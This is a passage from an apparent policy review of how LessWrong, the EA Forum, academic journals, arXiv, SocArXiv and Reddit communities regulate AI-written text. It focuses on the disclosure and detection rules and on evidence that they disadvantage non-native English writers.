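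Gwern's *LLM Acceptable-Use Policy* had earlier suggested a rule for LessWrong that combines the two concerns. A person must improve AI text before posting it, unless they present it as a sample of what an LLM can do. But a moderator who sees only the final text doesn't know what the person added.

A rule about wording can also miss serious faults. Commenters on LessWrong pointed to a post about solar storms, researched with an LLM, that the moderators had selected for special attention. According to one user, an expert who read it judged its plasma physics "mostly wrong". The March rule allows human-written text to include facts found with an LLM's help, so it would not have required a block for them. A moderator conceded that the post had more errors than he wanted, but thought its main argument still held and that most objections to using LLMs in its research missed the point.

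The case for checking whether AI wrote a post is mainly practical. LessWrong tells rejected newcomers that it receives many AI essays and papers every day and does not have time to review them all thoroughly. Evaluating a long essay's argument may take an hour, while running a detector takes seconds. The time saved justifies using a detector to decide which posts need closer attention, but it is a weaker reason to reject a post outright when its author can show a draft.

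### The EA Forum's move from disclosure to labels

The EA Forum first relied on authors to disclose their use of AI. *EA Forum LLM-use policy* (Tremlett and Francis, 2026), published on 7 May 2026, required authors who had an LLM write large parts of a post to say so at the top. The rule was a compromise between banning LLM text and leaving readers to vote on it. Tremlett and Francis rejected a ban because some writers find LLMs very helpful for expressing their ideas. They did not trust voting alone because an AI-written post can look worth reading but contain only a few ideas.

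Readers disagreed about where the notice should go. One argued that the first line should draw readers into the essay. Toby Tremlett replied that disclosure exists for readers, who might otherwise read half a post before finding out. Owen Cotton-Barratt thought that a notice at the top suggested something was wrong with the post, and that authors might forgo useful AI help to avoid it. Tremlett confirmed that he had meant to slightly discourage final drafting with AI, though he expected that this would seldom make posts worse.

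Tremlett and Francis gave up compulsory disclosure after less than two months. Some people who had not used AI, or had used it only for research, were adding unnecessary notices that made them look more dependent on AI than they were. Others used a notice to make low-effort generated text look respectable, claiming that they had substantially edited and endorsed it.

Since 3 July 2026 the forum has scanned every new post with Pangram, the commercial detector that OpenStreetMap's moderators also planned to use. The score puts the post in one of four bands: no label, "Partly AI-written", "Mostly AI-written" or "~Entirely AI Written". Comments and short posts called quick takes get no label, although the moderators would like authors to disclose AI use there. Authors can still describe how they used AI in a post.

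Moderators had already been using Pangram privately to decide which posts needed a notice, and considered it "remarkably accurate", though they gave no figures. A University of Chicago study quoted by Columbia Journalism Review found that Pangram made almost no errors on medium-length and long passages, but this result does not show how well it distinguishes between different kinds of AI help.

The bands make the forum less dependent on exact scores. If a band ran from 30% to 60%, scores of 40% and 50% would produce the same label, and a small error would matter only near a boundary. The moderators set the real boundaries so that some posts with a little AI writing would go unlabeled. This protects authors whose human-written posts get a slightly raised score, but it doesn't help if the detector mistakes a whole post for AI text.

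An author who disagrees with a label can e-mail the moderators or report their own post with an explanation. Authors can also see the label before publishing by saving a draft and waiting a few seconds, so they can dispute a mistaken label before anyone else sees it. This also lets someone keep editing a generated post until the label disappears, and it may tempt non-native writers to put errors back into their English, as the LessWrong user did.

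A label does not by itself remove a post or make it less visible. But the moderators move low-quality and off-topic posts off the front page, and they consider fully AI-written text "overwhelmingly likely" to be one or the other. They were also considering letting readers filter out AI-assisted posts, in which case a wrong or misleading label would hide a post completely from some readers.

### Redrafted English and the automatic label

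Tremlett and Francis recommend that non-native speakers ask an LLM to point out grammatical problems in a draft and then fix the problems themselves. Alternatively, writers can let the LLM redraft the post and explain this in a note at the top. The second recommendation dates from when disclosure was compulsory. The moderators kept it as advice when they introduced automatic labels, so a redrafted post may now have both the author's note and the site's label.

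Readers gave non-native writers different advice. titotal favoured disclosure because people who detect unexplained LLM writing assume it is spam, which is a shame when the author used the LLM only for translation. David T would rather read the author's own thoughts with a few grammar errors than a version in which an LLM has mixed them with similar ideas the author never had.

The automatic label cannot reliably separate redrafted text from generated text. If a Portuguese speaker spends six hours writing a 1,000-word post in imperfect English and an LLM then replaces most of the wording, the detector may put it in the same band as a post of the same length that someone else generated from a one-line prompt. The scores may sometimes differ, since Shan and colleagues found that AI-edited and fully generated texts have measurably different styles. But the forum's bands represent how much of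 the text is AI-written, not who supplied the ideas or how much work they did.

Corrections to a few sentences will probably go unlabelled because of where the moderators set the lowest boundary, so the first recommendation is fairly safe for writers who can make their own corrections. Those who need a full redraft can expect a label, and "Mostly AI-written" may describe their wording accurately but mislead readers about their contribution.

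Disputing the label might not help them. The procedure is for authors who disagree with how the forum has categorised a post, and in this case the detector may have classified the words correctly. The published policy does not say whether moderators would change a label because the author wrote the original draft, or what evidence would persuade them that a post written entirely by a human had been mislabelled.

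Authors can supply the missing information in a note, but a generated post can carry the same note, as the moderators found in May and June. Craig Green, another EA Forum user, suggested publishing the conversation with the LLM, and thought this might be especially helpful when a non-native speaker had used one to translate their thoughts. Readers could then see the writer's original words and how the LLM changed them. An author could fake this conversation, but that would take more effort than adding a note.

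## Journals and preprint servers: disclosure and author responsibility

Academic journals seldom ban LLM-written text. Most require authors to disclose how they used an LLM and take responsibility for what it wrote. Preprint servers, which post papers before other researchers have reviewed them, put more weight on responsibility. Non-native English writers have little choice about following journal rules, whereas they could leave a forum whose rules they disliked. Scientific careers depend on publishing in leading journals, and nearly all of those publish in English.

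### Which uses authors must declare

No major journal accepts an LLM as an author. Manusights' *Journal AI Policies in 2026* (2026) covers 49 policies from publishers, societies and individual journals. Of these, 45 rule out AI authorship and the other four do not address it. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals follow, gives the usual reason in *Use of AI by Authors*, which is that a chatbot can't be responsible for a paper's accuracy, integrity and originality, as an author must be.

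Disclosure is almost as common, with 44 of the 49 policies requiring it. But publishers disagree about whether authors must declare help with language.

| Rules | AI as author | Drafting by an LLM | Translation | Language editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICMJE | No | Declare | Declare | Declare |
| *Science* journals | No | Declare | Declare | Exempt |
| Springer Nature, publisher of *Nature* | No | Declare | Declare | Declare (exempt until 2026) |
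| Elsevier | No | Declare | Declare | Exempt for basic grammar, spelling and punctuation only |

ICMJE added a section on AI to its recommendations in January 2026. ICMJE's *Editors’ Role in Ensuring Responsible Use of AI* says that AI can be very helpful to people who are not writing in their primary language, and that using it to correct grammar is generally acceptable. It still expects authors to disclose this use in both the cover letter and the paper, and failing to do so may count as misconduct in some circumstances.

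In January 2023, *Science* editor-in-chief Holden Thorp announced a ban on papers containing text from ChatGPT or any other AI tool. He equated violations with plagiarism and altered images, according to Manusights' *Science (AAAS) AI Policy*. The *Science* journals reversed the ban in November 2023. According to Times Higher Education's *Science journals overturn ban on ChatGPT-authored papers* (2023), authors could then use AI to help write a paper if they disclosed it in the cover letter and acknowledgments and supplied the full prompt.

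The journals have since relaxed the rule further. In a January 2026 editorial quoted by Simanaitis (2026), in *Resisting A.I. Slop*, Thorp wrote that authors could use an LLM to make their text clearer without disclosing it. They must still disclose using one for drafting and, according to Manusights, for translation. However, under the journals' general editorial policies, authors should also mention AI "aids in the writing or presentation of the manuscript" in the cover letter, so a cautious author might declare language editing anyway.

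Springer Nature has tightened its disclosure rules. Until at least March 2026, its *AI guidance for our researchers and communities* exempted "AI assisted copy editing" from disclosure. This included changes to an author's wording for readability, style and tone, provided that the LLM did not create content. The current *AI guidance for researchers, editors and reviewers* tells authors to declare the same kind of editing.

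How much authors must declare is less clear. *Springer Nature journal policies* (2026), dated August, sorts AI uses by risk. Polishing language is in the lowest category, where disclosure "enhances trust", while "extensive copy editing" is in the middle one and is allowed only if disclosed. Another part of the current guidance calls for tool versions, dates of use and prompts. That is easy for someone who used an LLM once to draft a summary, but a non-native writer who pasted in one paragraph at a time over six months might have hundreds of prompts to report.

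Elsevier asks authors who use an AI tool to include a statement in the published article that names the tool, explains why they used it and describes how they checked the result. Elsevier's *Generative AI policies for journals* exempts basic checks of grammar, spelling and punctuation, but not substantive changes to sentence structure. Elsevier also advises authors to keep a separate record, such as prompts or tracked changes, in case an editor asks for it.

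### Who benefits from an exemption

Suppose three Brazilian biologists each write up the same experiment. The first writes fairly good English and has an LLM correct the articles and prepositions. The second writes rough English, and the LLM rebuilds most of the sentences. The third writes in Portuguese and has the LLM translate. All three did their own science and end up with similar English.

The first writer can submit to *Science* or Elsevier without declaring AI use. The second must declare it at Elsevier, but at *Science* the requirement depends on whether an editor would call the changes clarification or drafting. *Science* uses almost the same categories as the STM Association, which counts heavy rewriting as drafting. The third must declare it at both *Science* and Elsevier. An exemption for language editing, like Wikipedia's copyediting exception, therefore gives the most help to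 the people who need it least.

One reason to treat translation more strictly is that authors who read little English can't check an English translation of their work. Elsevier wants someone who understands both languages and the science to check it. But this is an argument for checking translations, and a declaration of AI use doesn't show that anyone has checked them.

Hosseini et al. (2025), in *Disclosing generative AI use for writing assistance should be voluntary*, would exempt all writing assistance from mandatory disclosure. Some of them had earlier argued for compulsory disclosure. They now think that help with writing can be separated from creating content, because an LLM does what its user requests, whether that is improving grammar or writing new sentences. LessWrong's moderators had found otherwise, and the claim is too optimistic for authors who cannot spot when an LLM changes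 their meaning without being asked.

A declaration would not prevent such a change either, though it might prompt a reviewer to look for one. The case for disclosure is stronger when the LLM supplied the content as well as the wording.

### How many authors disclose

Journals have few ways to check a declaration about AI use. ICMJE tells editors and reviewers not to upload manuscripts to AI systems that can't guarantee confidentiality, unless the authors agree. *AI guidance for researchers, editors and reviewers* warns that some detectors keep the texts people upload and train on them, which rules those detectors out for unpublished work. Editors therefore depend largely on authors' honesty, though ICMJE warns that authors may conceal AI use even when asked.

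Few authors have disclosed using AI. In a research letter in the medical journal *JAMA*, Roy Perlis and colleagues found that authors disclosed AI use in 3.3% of more than 105,000 manuscripts submitted to the JAMA Network journals. In a companion study, the figure for the BMJ's journals was 5.7%. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge in AI-Assisted Academic Writing* (He and Bu, 2025) reports that a full-text search of about 75,000 papers published since 2023 found 76 disclosures, or 0.1%.

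Estimates of actual use are much higher. Kobak and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-Assisted Writing in Biomedical Publications through Excess Vocabulary*, analysed over 15 million abstracts published from 2010 to 2024. They projected each word's frequency in 2024 from its frequency in earlier years, then measured the excess. From the excess use of words such as "delves", they estimated that LLMs had processed at least 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts. This is a minimum because an abstract can pass through an LLM without picking up any of these words.

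In *Quantifying Large Language Model Usage in Scientific Papers*, Liang and colleagues (2025) also used changes in word frequency to study 1.1 million papers and preprints up to September 2024. They estimated that LLM-modified text had reached 22% in computer science, but no more than 9% in mathematics and in the Nature portfolio of journals.

These studies and the disclosure counts cover different papers, so comparing their figures gives only a rough idea of the gap between AI use and disclosure. The American Association for Cancer Research compared the two in its own journals. It reported in 2025 that a detector had found LLM text in 23% of the abstracts submitted in 2024, and that fewer than a quarter of authors who used AI had disclosed it, although the submission process required them to.

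Some of this nondisclosure breaks no rule. Many of the papers that He and Bu searched came from journals that did not require a declaration for language editing, and authors can disclose in a cover letter that is never published. Language editing is also the use that authors declare most often. Among the JAMA Network manuscripts with a disclosure, 68% mentioned correcting or refining language. If the journals exempted language editing, the share of manuscripts with a disclosure could fall from 3.3% to about 1%, even if authors used AI exactly as before.

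He and Bu also compared journals with and without AI policies, in a larger sample of 5.2 million papers from 5,114 journals. AI-assisted writing grew about equally in both groups. The policies mostly ask for disclosure, which would not necessarily reduce use, so this result doesn't show that they failed at their own aim. The 76 disclosures are stronger evidence that they did. A reader who sees no declaration on a paper learns almost nothing about how its authors wrote it.

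### arXiv's one-year ban

arXiv, the main preprint server for physics, mathematics and computer science, asks authors to report significant use of generative AI. It also holds each of them fully responsible for a paper's contents, "irrespective of how the contents were generated", in the wording quoted in *Policies on Generative AI for Scholarly Writing*. In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced a penalty for authors who neglect that responsibility.

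arXiv bars authors from submitting for a year if a submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check what an LLM wrote. After that, a peer-reviewed journal or conference must accept their papers before arXiv will post them. Dietterich's examples of such evidence, reported by 404 Media, include references to works that don't exist, comments from the LLM to its user, such as an offer to revise a summary, and a table with a note to fill in the real numbers.

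A moderator must find the evidence and a section chair must confirm it before arXiv imposes the ban, and the authors can then appeal, according to The Next Web. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) that software picks out suspect papers and that readers can file a complaint about any that arXiv has already posted. He also described a milder peer-review requirement than the one in the announcement. It applies in "a number of cases", depending on the offence, and typically ends after three accepted papers.

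arXiv uses the software to decide which papers to examine, but an author's style is no ground for a ban. An author could have an LLM rewrite every sentence, check the result and face no penalty. This makes the rule safer for non-native writers than one that depends on whether their English sounds human. Stack Exchange came close to the same standard in 2023, when it allowed moderators to treat leftover text from ChatGPT as an admission. But Stack Exchange was enforcing a ban on use, so it missed everyone who deleted the leftovers. arXiv permits use, and an author who deletes them has done some of the checking it wants.

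Fabricated references are common enough to keep moderators busy, but most papers written with an LLM do not seem to contain any. Topaz and colleagues audited about 2.5 million biomedical papers, according to a summary by Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University. They found a fabricated reference in one paper in 2,828 in 2023, and in one in 277 (0.36%) in the first seven weeks of 2026. Even if the share of papers written with LLM help had stayed at 13.5%, Kobak and colleagues' minimum estimate, fewer than 3% of those papers would have had a fabricated reference that the audit could detect.

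Checking references by computer also produces mistakes. Tay ran 100 references from two academic search tools through a checking service, which matched 93 to real works and marked seven as suspicious, though all seven were real. Several lacked a standard identifier, and others had titles that differed between versions. Papers that cite research in other languages could be especially prone to these false alarms, because an author may translate a title that databases list only in the original language. arXiv's second reviewer is a useful safeguard if someone looks for the work itself.

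The penalty can also fall on people who did nothing careless. arXiv normally holds all co-authors jointly responsible, as long as they consented to be listed. If a colleague editing the English leaves "Here is the polished version" above the abstract, everyone on a four-person paper could be banned for a year. CERN Courier reports that arXiv would instead let a collaboration of thousands find and sanction the member responsible.

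Research integrity specialists disagreed about whether arXiv could enforce the ban. Anna Abalkina of the Free University of Berlin welcomed it in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), saying it was aimed mainly at paper mills, businesses that sell fake research. Reese Richardson of Northwestern University cited an estimate that thousands of manuscripts with invented references would appear on arXiv each year. He said staff would have to judge each case and answer appeals, and that careless authors would have little reason to change if staff pursued only a few cases. arXiv received over 30,000 submissions in March 2026, twice the monthly number in 2020.

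### English-only submissions

Three months before it announced the ban, arXiv made LLMs harder for some authors to avoid. Since 11 February 2026 it has required every paper to be in English or to come with a full English translation, whereas previously only the abstract had to be in English. Feder reported that the availability of free translation software was the deciding factor, and that some researchers detested the policy. Only about 1% of submissions were in other languages.

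arXiv explicitly allows AI translation. But Ralph Wijers, who chairs its editorial advisory council, called such translation "good but not good enough" and advised authors to verify it, according to Slashdot. Authors who know little English are thus free to use a tool that arXiv considers imperfect, and are fully responsible for mistakes they may be unable to see. The ban probably won't reach ordinary mistranslations, which are hardly incontrovertible evidence of carelessness. It could reach a leftover remark from the translating LLM, which a person who can't read the English might mistake for part of the text.

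SSRN, a preprint server used mainly in the social sciences, has gone further. *Does SSRN accept non-English submissions?* (2026) explains that SSRN has refused papers in other languages since December 2025, even those with an English title and abstract, and that it offers no translation. SSRN cites a sustained rise in submissions and problems with research integrity. Papers in other languages take more work to check, but SSRN doesn't claim that they are more often fraudulent. Unless they are, neither reason has much to do with the people excluded.

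### SocArXiv's reliance on human judgement

SocArXiv, a preprint server for the social sciences, published an AI policy in March 2026 after turning away most papers about AI for about three months. In an announcement, its director, Philip Cohen, said the policy's aims include reducing the volume of LLM-generated content, sparing moderators work and encouraging honest disclosure. He suggested that LLM-produced papers could go to aiXiv, a server that accepts them.

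Cohen wrote that SocArXiv's moderators insist on "making human judgments" and will not defer to automated systems or join an arms race against them. They try to be fair but do not promise an "algorithmically pure" policy. Authors can appeal, and SocArXiv expects to revise the policy as things change.

arXiv also leaves the decision to people, so the difference lies in what starts an investigation and what counts as proof. At arXiv, software can single out a paper, but a sanction needs evidence that an outsider could verify. SocArXiv avoids the errors of detectors. In exchange, authors depend on moderators' "perception, judgment, and experience", which is harder to dispute than a missing reference. A sociologist from Jakarta who writes careful, formulaic English can show that every source in a paper exists. Showing that a moderator has misread the style is much more difficult.

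However, being turned away by SocArXiv does an author much less damage than a year's ban, and the author can post the paper elsewhere. Human judgement also allows moderators to advise people. Cohen mentions independent researchers who want to meet scholarly standards but need guidance, and non-native writers could benefit from the same help. Such guidance would be hard to offer at arXiv's scale.

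### What writing in English costs

*The Manifold Costs of Being a Non-Native English Speaker in Science* (Amano et al., 2023) gives the most detailed figures on the burden of English, from a survey of 908 environmental scientists in eight countries, including Britain, Nigeria, Japan and Bolivia. Among early-career researchers, non-native speakers needed up to 91% more time than native speakers to read a paper in English and up to 51% more to write one, depending on the group.

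Non-native speakers were also about 2.5 times as likely to report that a journal had rejected a paper because of its English, and 12.5 times as likely to report requests to improve the English. Both figures rely on respondents' memories, and the rejection figure is less certain because editors often give several reasons for a rejection. Native speakers might have forgotten complaints about their English or not recognised them, but faulty memory is unlikely to explain a ratio as large as 12.5.

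English editing is expensive for researchers in poorer countries. Ramírez-Castañeda (2020) surveyed Colombian biologists in *Disadvantages in Preparing and Publishing Scientific Papers Caused by the Dominance of the English Language in Science*. Editing or translating one article cost between a quarter and a half of a doctoral student's monthly income. Of the doctoral students, 43.5% said journals had rejected their papers or asked for revisions because of English grammar.

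An LLM costs far less than a professional editor, is available at any hour, and can correct draft after draft. Journals have long accepted professional language editing, and many recommend it. A rule that made LLM editing much riskier than paid editing would favour authors whose institutions can afford an editor.

### Whether LLMs have narrowed the gap

LLMs seem to have raised the output of researchers in Asia more than that of other groups. Kusumegi and colleagues (2025) studied about two million preprints on arXiv, SSRN and the biology server bioRxiv in *Scientific Production in the Era of Large Language Models*. They used signs of LLM text in abstracts to estimate when each author started using an LLM, then compared that author's later output with that of similar authors who hadn't started. Adopters in every group posted more papers. For people with Asian names at Asian institutions,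 the increase ranged from 43.0% to 89.3%, depending on the server. The smallest increase in any group was 23.7%.

Saving time on writing would produce this pattern, but other things could too. People may start using an LLM when they already have several papers to finish, and comparing them with similar authors only partly corrects for that. Names and institutions are also imperfect indicators of how well someone writes English. And the study counts preprints, which don't need a journal's acceptance, so it shows that these researchers wrote more but doesn't show whether journals treated them better.

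In *ChatGPT as Linguistic Equalizer?*, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared abstracts by native and non-native English speakers among 2.8 million articles from 2020 to 2024. After ChatGPT's release, the vocabulary of non-native speakers became significantly more varied relative to that of native speakers. More varied vocabulary doesn't necessarily make writing clearer, since scientific prose is often easier to follow when it repeats the same term for the same thing.

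Kusumegi and colleagues found that, in papers written without an LLM, more complex language was associated with a better chance of publication. The relationship reversed in papers written with an LLM, where complex language was associated with weaker work. Reviewers who used to take sophisticated English as a sign of competence therefore have good reason to stop. That could help people who write plainly, but it could equally hurt non-native writers who use an LLM to sound more like the papers they read.

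### Whether reviewers still penalise non-native writers

Reviewers can mark down the science in a paper because of its English. In *Preliminary Evidence of Linguistic Bias in Academic Reviewing*, Politzer-Ahles and colleagues (2020) asked academics to rate the scientific quality of abstracts that had the same content but differed in whether they followed the conventions of international academic English. The academics gave higher ratings to the abstracts that did. The experiment was small, and reviewers of a full paper have more evidence to judge than an abstract provides. But if the effect holds for full papers, language help could improve an author's chances of acceptance without any change to the research.

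The best evidence on what changed after ChatGPT's release comes from ICLR, a large machine learning conference that publishes its reviews. Lepp and Smith (2025), in *"You Cannot Sound Like GPT"*, analysed almost 80,000 of them. Reviewers criticised the clarity of the writing more when authors came from institutions in countries where English is less widely spoken. This difference changed only slightly after 2022, even though LLMs can now correct most of the errors that used to identify such authors.

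Lepp and Smith interviewed 14 participants in the conference to find out why. Reviewers associated certain features of writing with certain language backgrounds, and those backgrounds with the quality of the science. ChatGPT had hidden some of these features, but its style had become a new one. Authors knew this and described having to remove anything that might reveal them as non-native speakers. The LessWrong user who put errors back into a corrected text was responding to the same pressure in the opposite way.

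Fourteen interviews are too few to show how common these habits are, and computer scientists probably recognise LLM prose more readily than reviewers in most fields. Reviewers may also have been right that some papers from these countries were less clear, because fixing the grammar of a badly organised argument doesn't make it easy to follow. Even so, the small change after 2022 makes it hard to believe that LLMs have removed the disadvantage.

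Native speakers may also be better at hiding their use of LLMs. Kobak and colleagues found more signs of LLM text in abstracts from some countries where English is not the main language, but cautioned that native speakers could be using LLMs just as often and deleting the words that sound unnatural. If so, reviewers who react to ChatGPT's style will mostly catch the people who are least confident in their English.

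Exempting language editing from disclosure does not change how reviewers react to the text itself. It does keep authors from drawing attention to help that a reviewer might not have noticed, and it protects them from a misconduct charge if they forget to mention that help. Springer Nature's authors lost both benefits in 2026. In the policies Manusights examined, the declaration most often goes in the methods section or the acknowledgments, where reviewers can normally read it before they judge the paper.

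Journals could instead collect declarations at submission and show them only to editors until the reviews are in. The STM Association already advises publishers to decide separately what authors must tell editors and reviewers and what they must tell readers. Having different disclosure rules for editors and reviewers as well would let an editor ask about a suspicious passage without prompting reviewers to mark down a paper because its author had help with English.

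## Whom moderators and readers suspect of using AI

At the ICLR conference, reviewers held ChatGPT's style against authors even though the rules allowed help with language. How often this happens elsewhere depends on how well people recognise AI text and whom they suspect when they are unsure. This section starts with Reddit because volunteer moderators there write and enforce separate rules for each community, or subreddit.

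### Rules across Reddit

Lloyd, Gosciak and colleagues (2025), in *AI Rules?*, collected the published rules of English-language subreddits in July 2023 and November 2024. They refined an LLM's instructions until it agreed closely with human coders, then used it to find the rules about AI. Among the 227,737 subreddits that appeared both times, the share with an AI rule rose from 0.6% to 1.2%, and among the largest 1%, from 8.4% to 17.1%. The higher figures of 4% and 20% for summer 2023 came from a keyword search, which they acknowledged might be imprecise.

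AI rules were most common in communities where people share pictures. Art and celebrity communities made up 31% of the subreddits with AI rules but 6% of those with other rules. Social support communities were less likely than others to have AI rules. Lloyd and colleagues suggest that communities write rules after a disagreement, so members of a support group may not need a rule because they already agree. In such a group, a newcomer who uses an LLM to describe an illness in a second language could offend people without breaking any written rule.

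The 4,458 AI rules in the 2024 data rarely address writing in detail. Of these rules, 57% mention images or art and only 7% mention text specifically, although many refer to "content" in general. About 55% are unqualified bans, such as "No AI-generated content", and 18% involve disclosure.

Only 16% of the rules mention using AI to edit, assist or enhance, and not all of these allow it. One painting community, for example, forbids AI-assisted work along with generated work. Lloyd and colleagues did not count how many rules exempt help with language, but the number must be small. Under most rules, a member who has an LLM correct their grammar has to guess whether the result counts as AI-generated.

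*Does Your Sub-reddit Allow AI-Generated Content?* (2026), a University of Washington student project by r/under_the_algorithm, found that 706 of 4,335 subreddits with more than 100,000 members (16%) had an AI rule in May 2026. This is close to the 2024 figure for the largest 1%, but the newer sample probably includes smaller communities, so the two figures don't show whether the share with AI rules has stopped growing. The project's page also gives conflicting accounts of whether outright bans have become more dominant.

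Vague rules may soon matter more because LLMs are starting to help enforce them. *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (Horne, 2026) describes an optional Reddit tool that uses LLMs to judge whether a post violates the "intent" of a subreddit's rule. Moderators choose whether it flags suspected violations for review or removes them automatically. Reddit had tested it in more than 700 communities by August 2026 and planned a wider release later that year. If a rule is just "No AI", the tool has no basis for deciding whether a translated post is allowed.

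### A subreddit that turned away non-English speakers

In October 2026 the moderators of r/opensource, a large subreddit about open-source software, banned projects that use AI or were made with it. Zorz (2026) reports in *r/opensource bans AI projects, and solo devs go down with them* that they also told non-English speakers to "find a different community", because the moderators "cannot distinguish between AI-written and AI-translated" text. They permanently ban anyone who tries to post and then asks for an exception.

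The moderators are probably right that they can't tell the two apart from the text alone. But the ban is on software projects, and the language of an announcement is very weak evidence of how its author wrote the code. Open-source projects usually publish their code and its history, which would be better evidence. Another r/opensource moderator publicly disagreed with the language rule and its wording in the announcement. The moderators promised to revisit the rules, but *Reddit's open-source AI ban is punishing the independent developers* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that they had not settled the matter by 27 October.

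Most communities don't exclude people this openly. When a rule allows AI translation or editing, the outcome depends on what makes a moderator suspicious.

### What moderators look for

The fifteen moderators Lloyd and colleagues interviewed in 2023 described four kinds of evidence for suspecting AI use. Twelve looked for telltale words, phrases or structures. Six looked at the account, including its age and earlier posts. Four noticed when a post departed from their community's usual style, and four used their knowledge of the subject to spot false or incoherent claims.

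Three of the signs that moderators look for can easily count against non-native writers. A moderator of r/changemyview, a debating community, became suspicious when a post read very differently from the same person's replies. Someone who writes short replies in their own English but has a long post translated will show the same difference. A moderator of AskHistorians, where experts answer questions about history, said AI answers felt "very formal", but people who learned English from textbooks can sound formal too. New accounts also look suspicious, though they often belong to real newcomers. Factual errors, another sign, have much less to do with how well someone writes English.

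Six moderators also pasted posts into AI detectors, which they did not fully trust. One who had tested a detector on short texts said it flagged every poem as AI-generated.

The moderators worried about punishing the wrong person. One from r/explainlikeimfive said the team might watch an account for a while before banning it. The r/changemyview moderators tried to talk to the user first. Still, most of the fifteen moderators were confident in their methods and unaware that these might be biased. They may have had little reason to doubt them, because when someone leaves after a wrongful removal, the moderators often have no way to discover the mistake.

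Some of the moderators were sympathetic to non-native writers. One from AskHistorians would accept an answer that an expert wrote in German and translated with ChatGPT, because the intellectual contribution was the expert's. But the moderator would still have to recognise the answer as a translation. r/WritingPrompts, where people practise writing fiction, allowed no AI use.

### Reports of false accusations

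Gilbert (2026), who studies online communities and moderates AskHistorians, reports in *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now* that members there increasingly accuse each other of being or using AI but seldom accuse the actual bots. The accused are often real people with expertise, and one was a famous historian who had taken part for years. The moderators remove public accusations, but have also banned real people whom they mistook for bots. Their policy allows some AI use and lets people appeal, yet Gilbert has seen people withdraw after a false accusation.

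According to Gilbert, the accused are often people with disabilities or people learning English, especially those from former Commonwealth countries. Gilbert is well placed to notice this pattern but gives no counts. Showing that members accuse these groups more often would require comparing the number of accusations against each group with how much it posts, and checking which accusations were true.

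Other collections of cases have the same limitation. *Unpacking Generative AI in Education* (2025) identified 108 Reddit posts by students who said they had been falsely accused of cheating with AI, and 33 by students who had cheated and been caught. These counts don't show the ratio of false to true accusations, because innocent students have more reason to complain in public and guilty ones may claim to be innocent.

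In May 2026, critics accused the eventual winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using AI. *Granta*, which had published the story, asked Claude whether AI had written it, and many people mocked the magazine for this. The author was later cleared of misconduct. Cases like this can show that an accusation was wrong or unproven, but measuring how often readers are wrong requires experiments with texts whose origin the researchers know.

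### How well readers recognise AI text

In most experiments, ordinary readers do little better than chance at identifying AI writing. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 in which people tried to distinguish AI content from human content. Only two of the 24 results for text were clearly better than chance. The table gives some of the results Ramos collected.

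| Readers | Texts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 576 Hungarian-speaking adults | Stories in Hungarian | 66% correct |
| 63 university lecturers | Excerpts resembling German theses | Recognised 57% of AI texts and 64% of human texts |
| 60 trainee teachers | School essays | 49.9% correct |
| 17 medical school admissions readers | Personal statements | 56% correct |
| 20 university English instructors | English-to-Arabic translations | Recognised 28% of machine translations |
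| 2 raters of physical therapy applicants | Personal statements | 97% and 99% accurate |

Ramos's count may somewhat understate how well readers can identify AI writing. The margin of error for each result depends on how many people took part, not on how many texts they judged, so even near-perfect scores from only two raters can't count as clearly better than chance. Several of the other studies were also small, so nobody knows how good some groups of readers are.

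For a person facing an accusation, what matters most is the false positive rate, which is how often readers mistake human writing for AI writing. The lecturers recognised 64% of the human texts, which implies a false positive rate of about 36%. People may not realise they are this unreliable. Pang and colleagues surveyed members of online knowledge communities, who were confident that they could recognise AI content, but more than half of Americans in a Pew survey that Gilbert cites were not confident.

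People who often use LLMs for writing are much better at recognizing AI text. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired readers to judge whether 300 English non-fiction articles were written by AI. The majority vote of five frequent users was wrong on only one article. These readers had no special training, and they remained accurate when the researchers paraphrased the AI text to disguise it. They relied heavily on particular words but also noticed subtler features.

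Readers in this test had to label whole articles as either human-written or AI-generated. The test doesn't show how they would judge a three-sentence comment, or a person's own draft after an LLM had corrected it. Moderators often face these harder cases when deciding whether a member broke a rule.

It is also uncertain whether frequent users would do as well with the models of late 2026. The AI articles came from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-pro, since surpassed by newer models. A reader who learned to look for words those models overused could miss text from a newer one and keep suspecting people who happen to use those words.

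However, AI text can still be distinguished from human text. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, found that the leading LLMs now recognise it about as well as specialised detectors do. The models' explanations refer to features that earlier researchers had also described, so an experienced reader still has something to notice. But these results are for software and don't show that people can do the same.

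### Who attracts suspicion when the text is the same

Readers' suspicions may also depend on who they think the writer is. Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman (2024) tested this in *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* with profiles of fictional freelance writers. American participants read press releases and rated how likely each freelancer was to have used AI. They saw profiles with different names and photographs, so that the writer appeared to be, for example, Jun Liu or Brett Larsen.

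People had written all the press releases. To make half of them sound more like AI, the researchers replaced common words with rarer ones and made three sentences in each wordier. Each participant saw both styles from both groups being compared. The percentages below show how often participants wrongly thought the text was AI-generated.

| Comparison | Higher rate | Lower rate | Statistically significant? |
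|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Men, 42.2% | Women, 35.3% | Yes |
| Race | White, 40.2% | Black, 37.2% | No |
| Nationality | East Asian, 42.0% | White American, 35.1% | Only in the simpler analysis |

The overall rates of suspicion are probably higher than they would be on a forum, because the researchers told participants that the freelancers might have used AI. The differences between groups are more informative. An East Asian name and face raised suspicion by about seven percentage points, but this difference was no longer significant when the analysis included writing style and allowed its effect to vary with nationality.

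Writing style cannot explain the overall difference in suspicion, because both groups had the same mix of styles. The fuller analysis may have estimated the effect of nationality less precisely. With 272 participants, the experiment provides weak evidence that readers suspect East Asian writers more often, and a larger experiment could settle the question.

Kadoma and colleagues suggest that participants may have shown such a difference because they assumed that the East Asian freelancers were good with technology, or that the freelancers needed help with English. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it did not mention anyone's first language.

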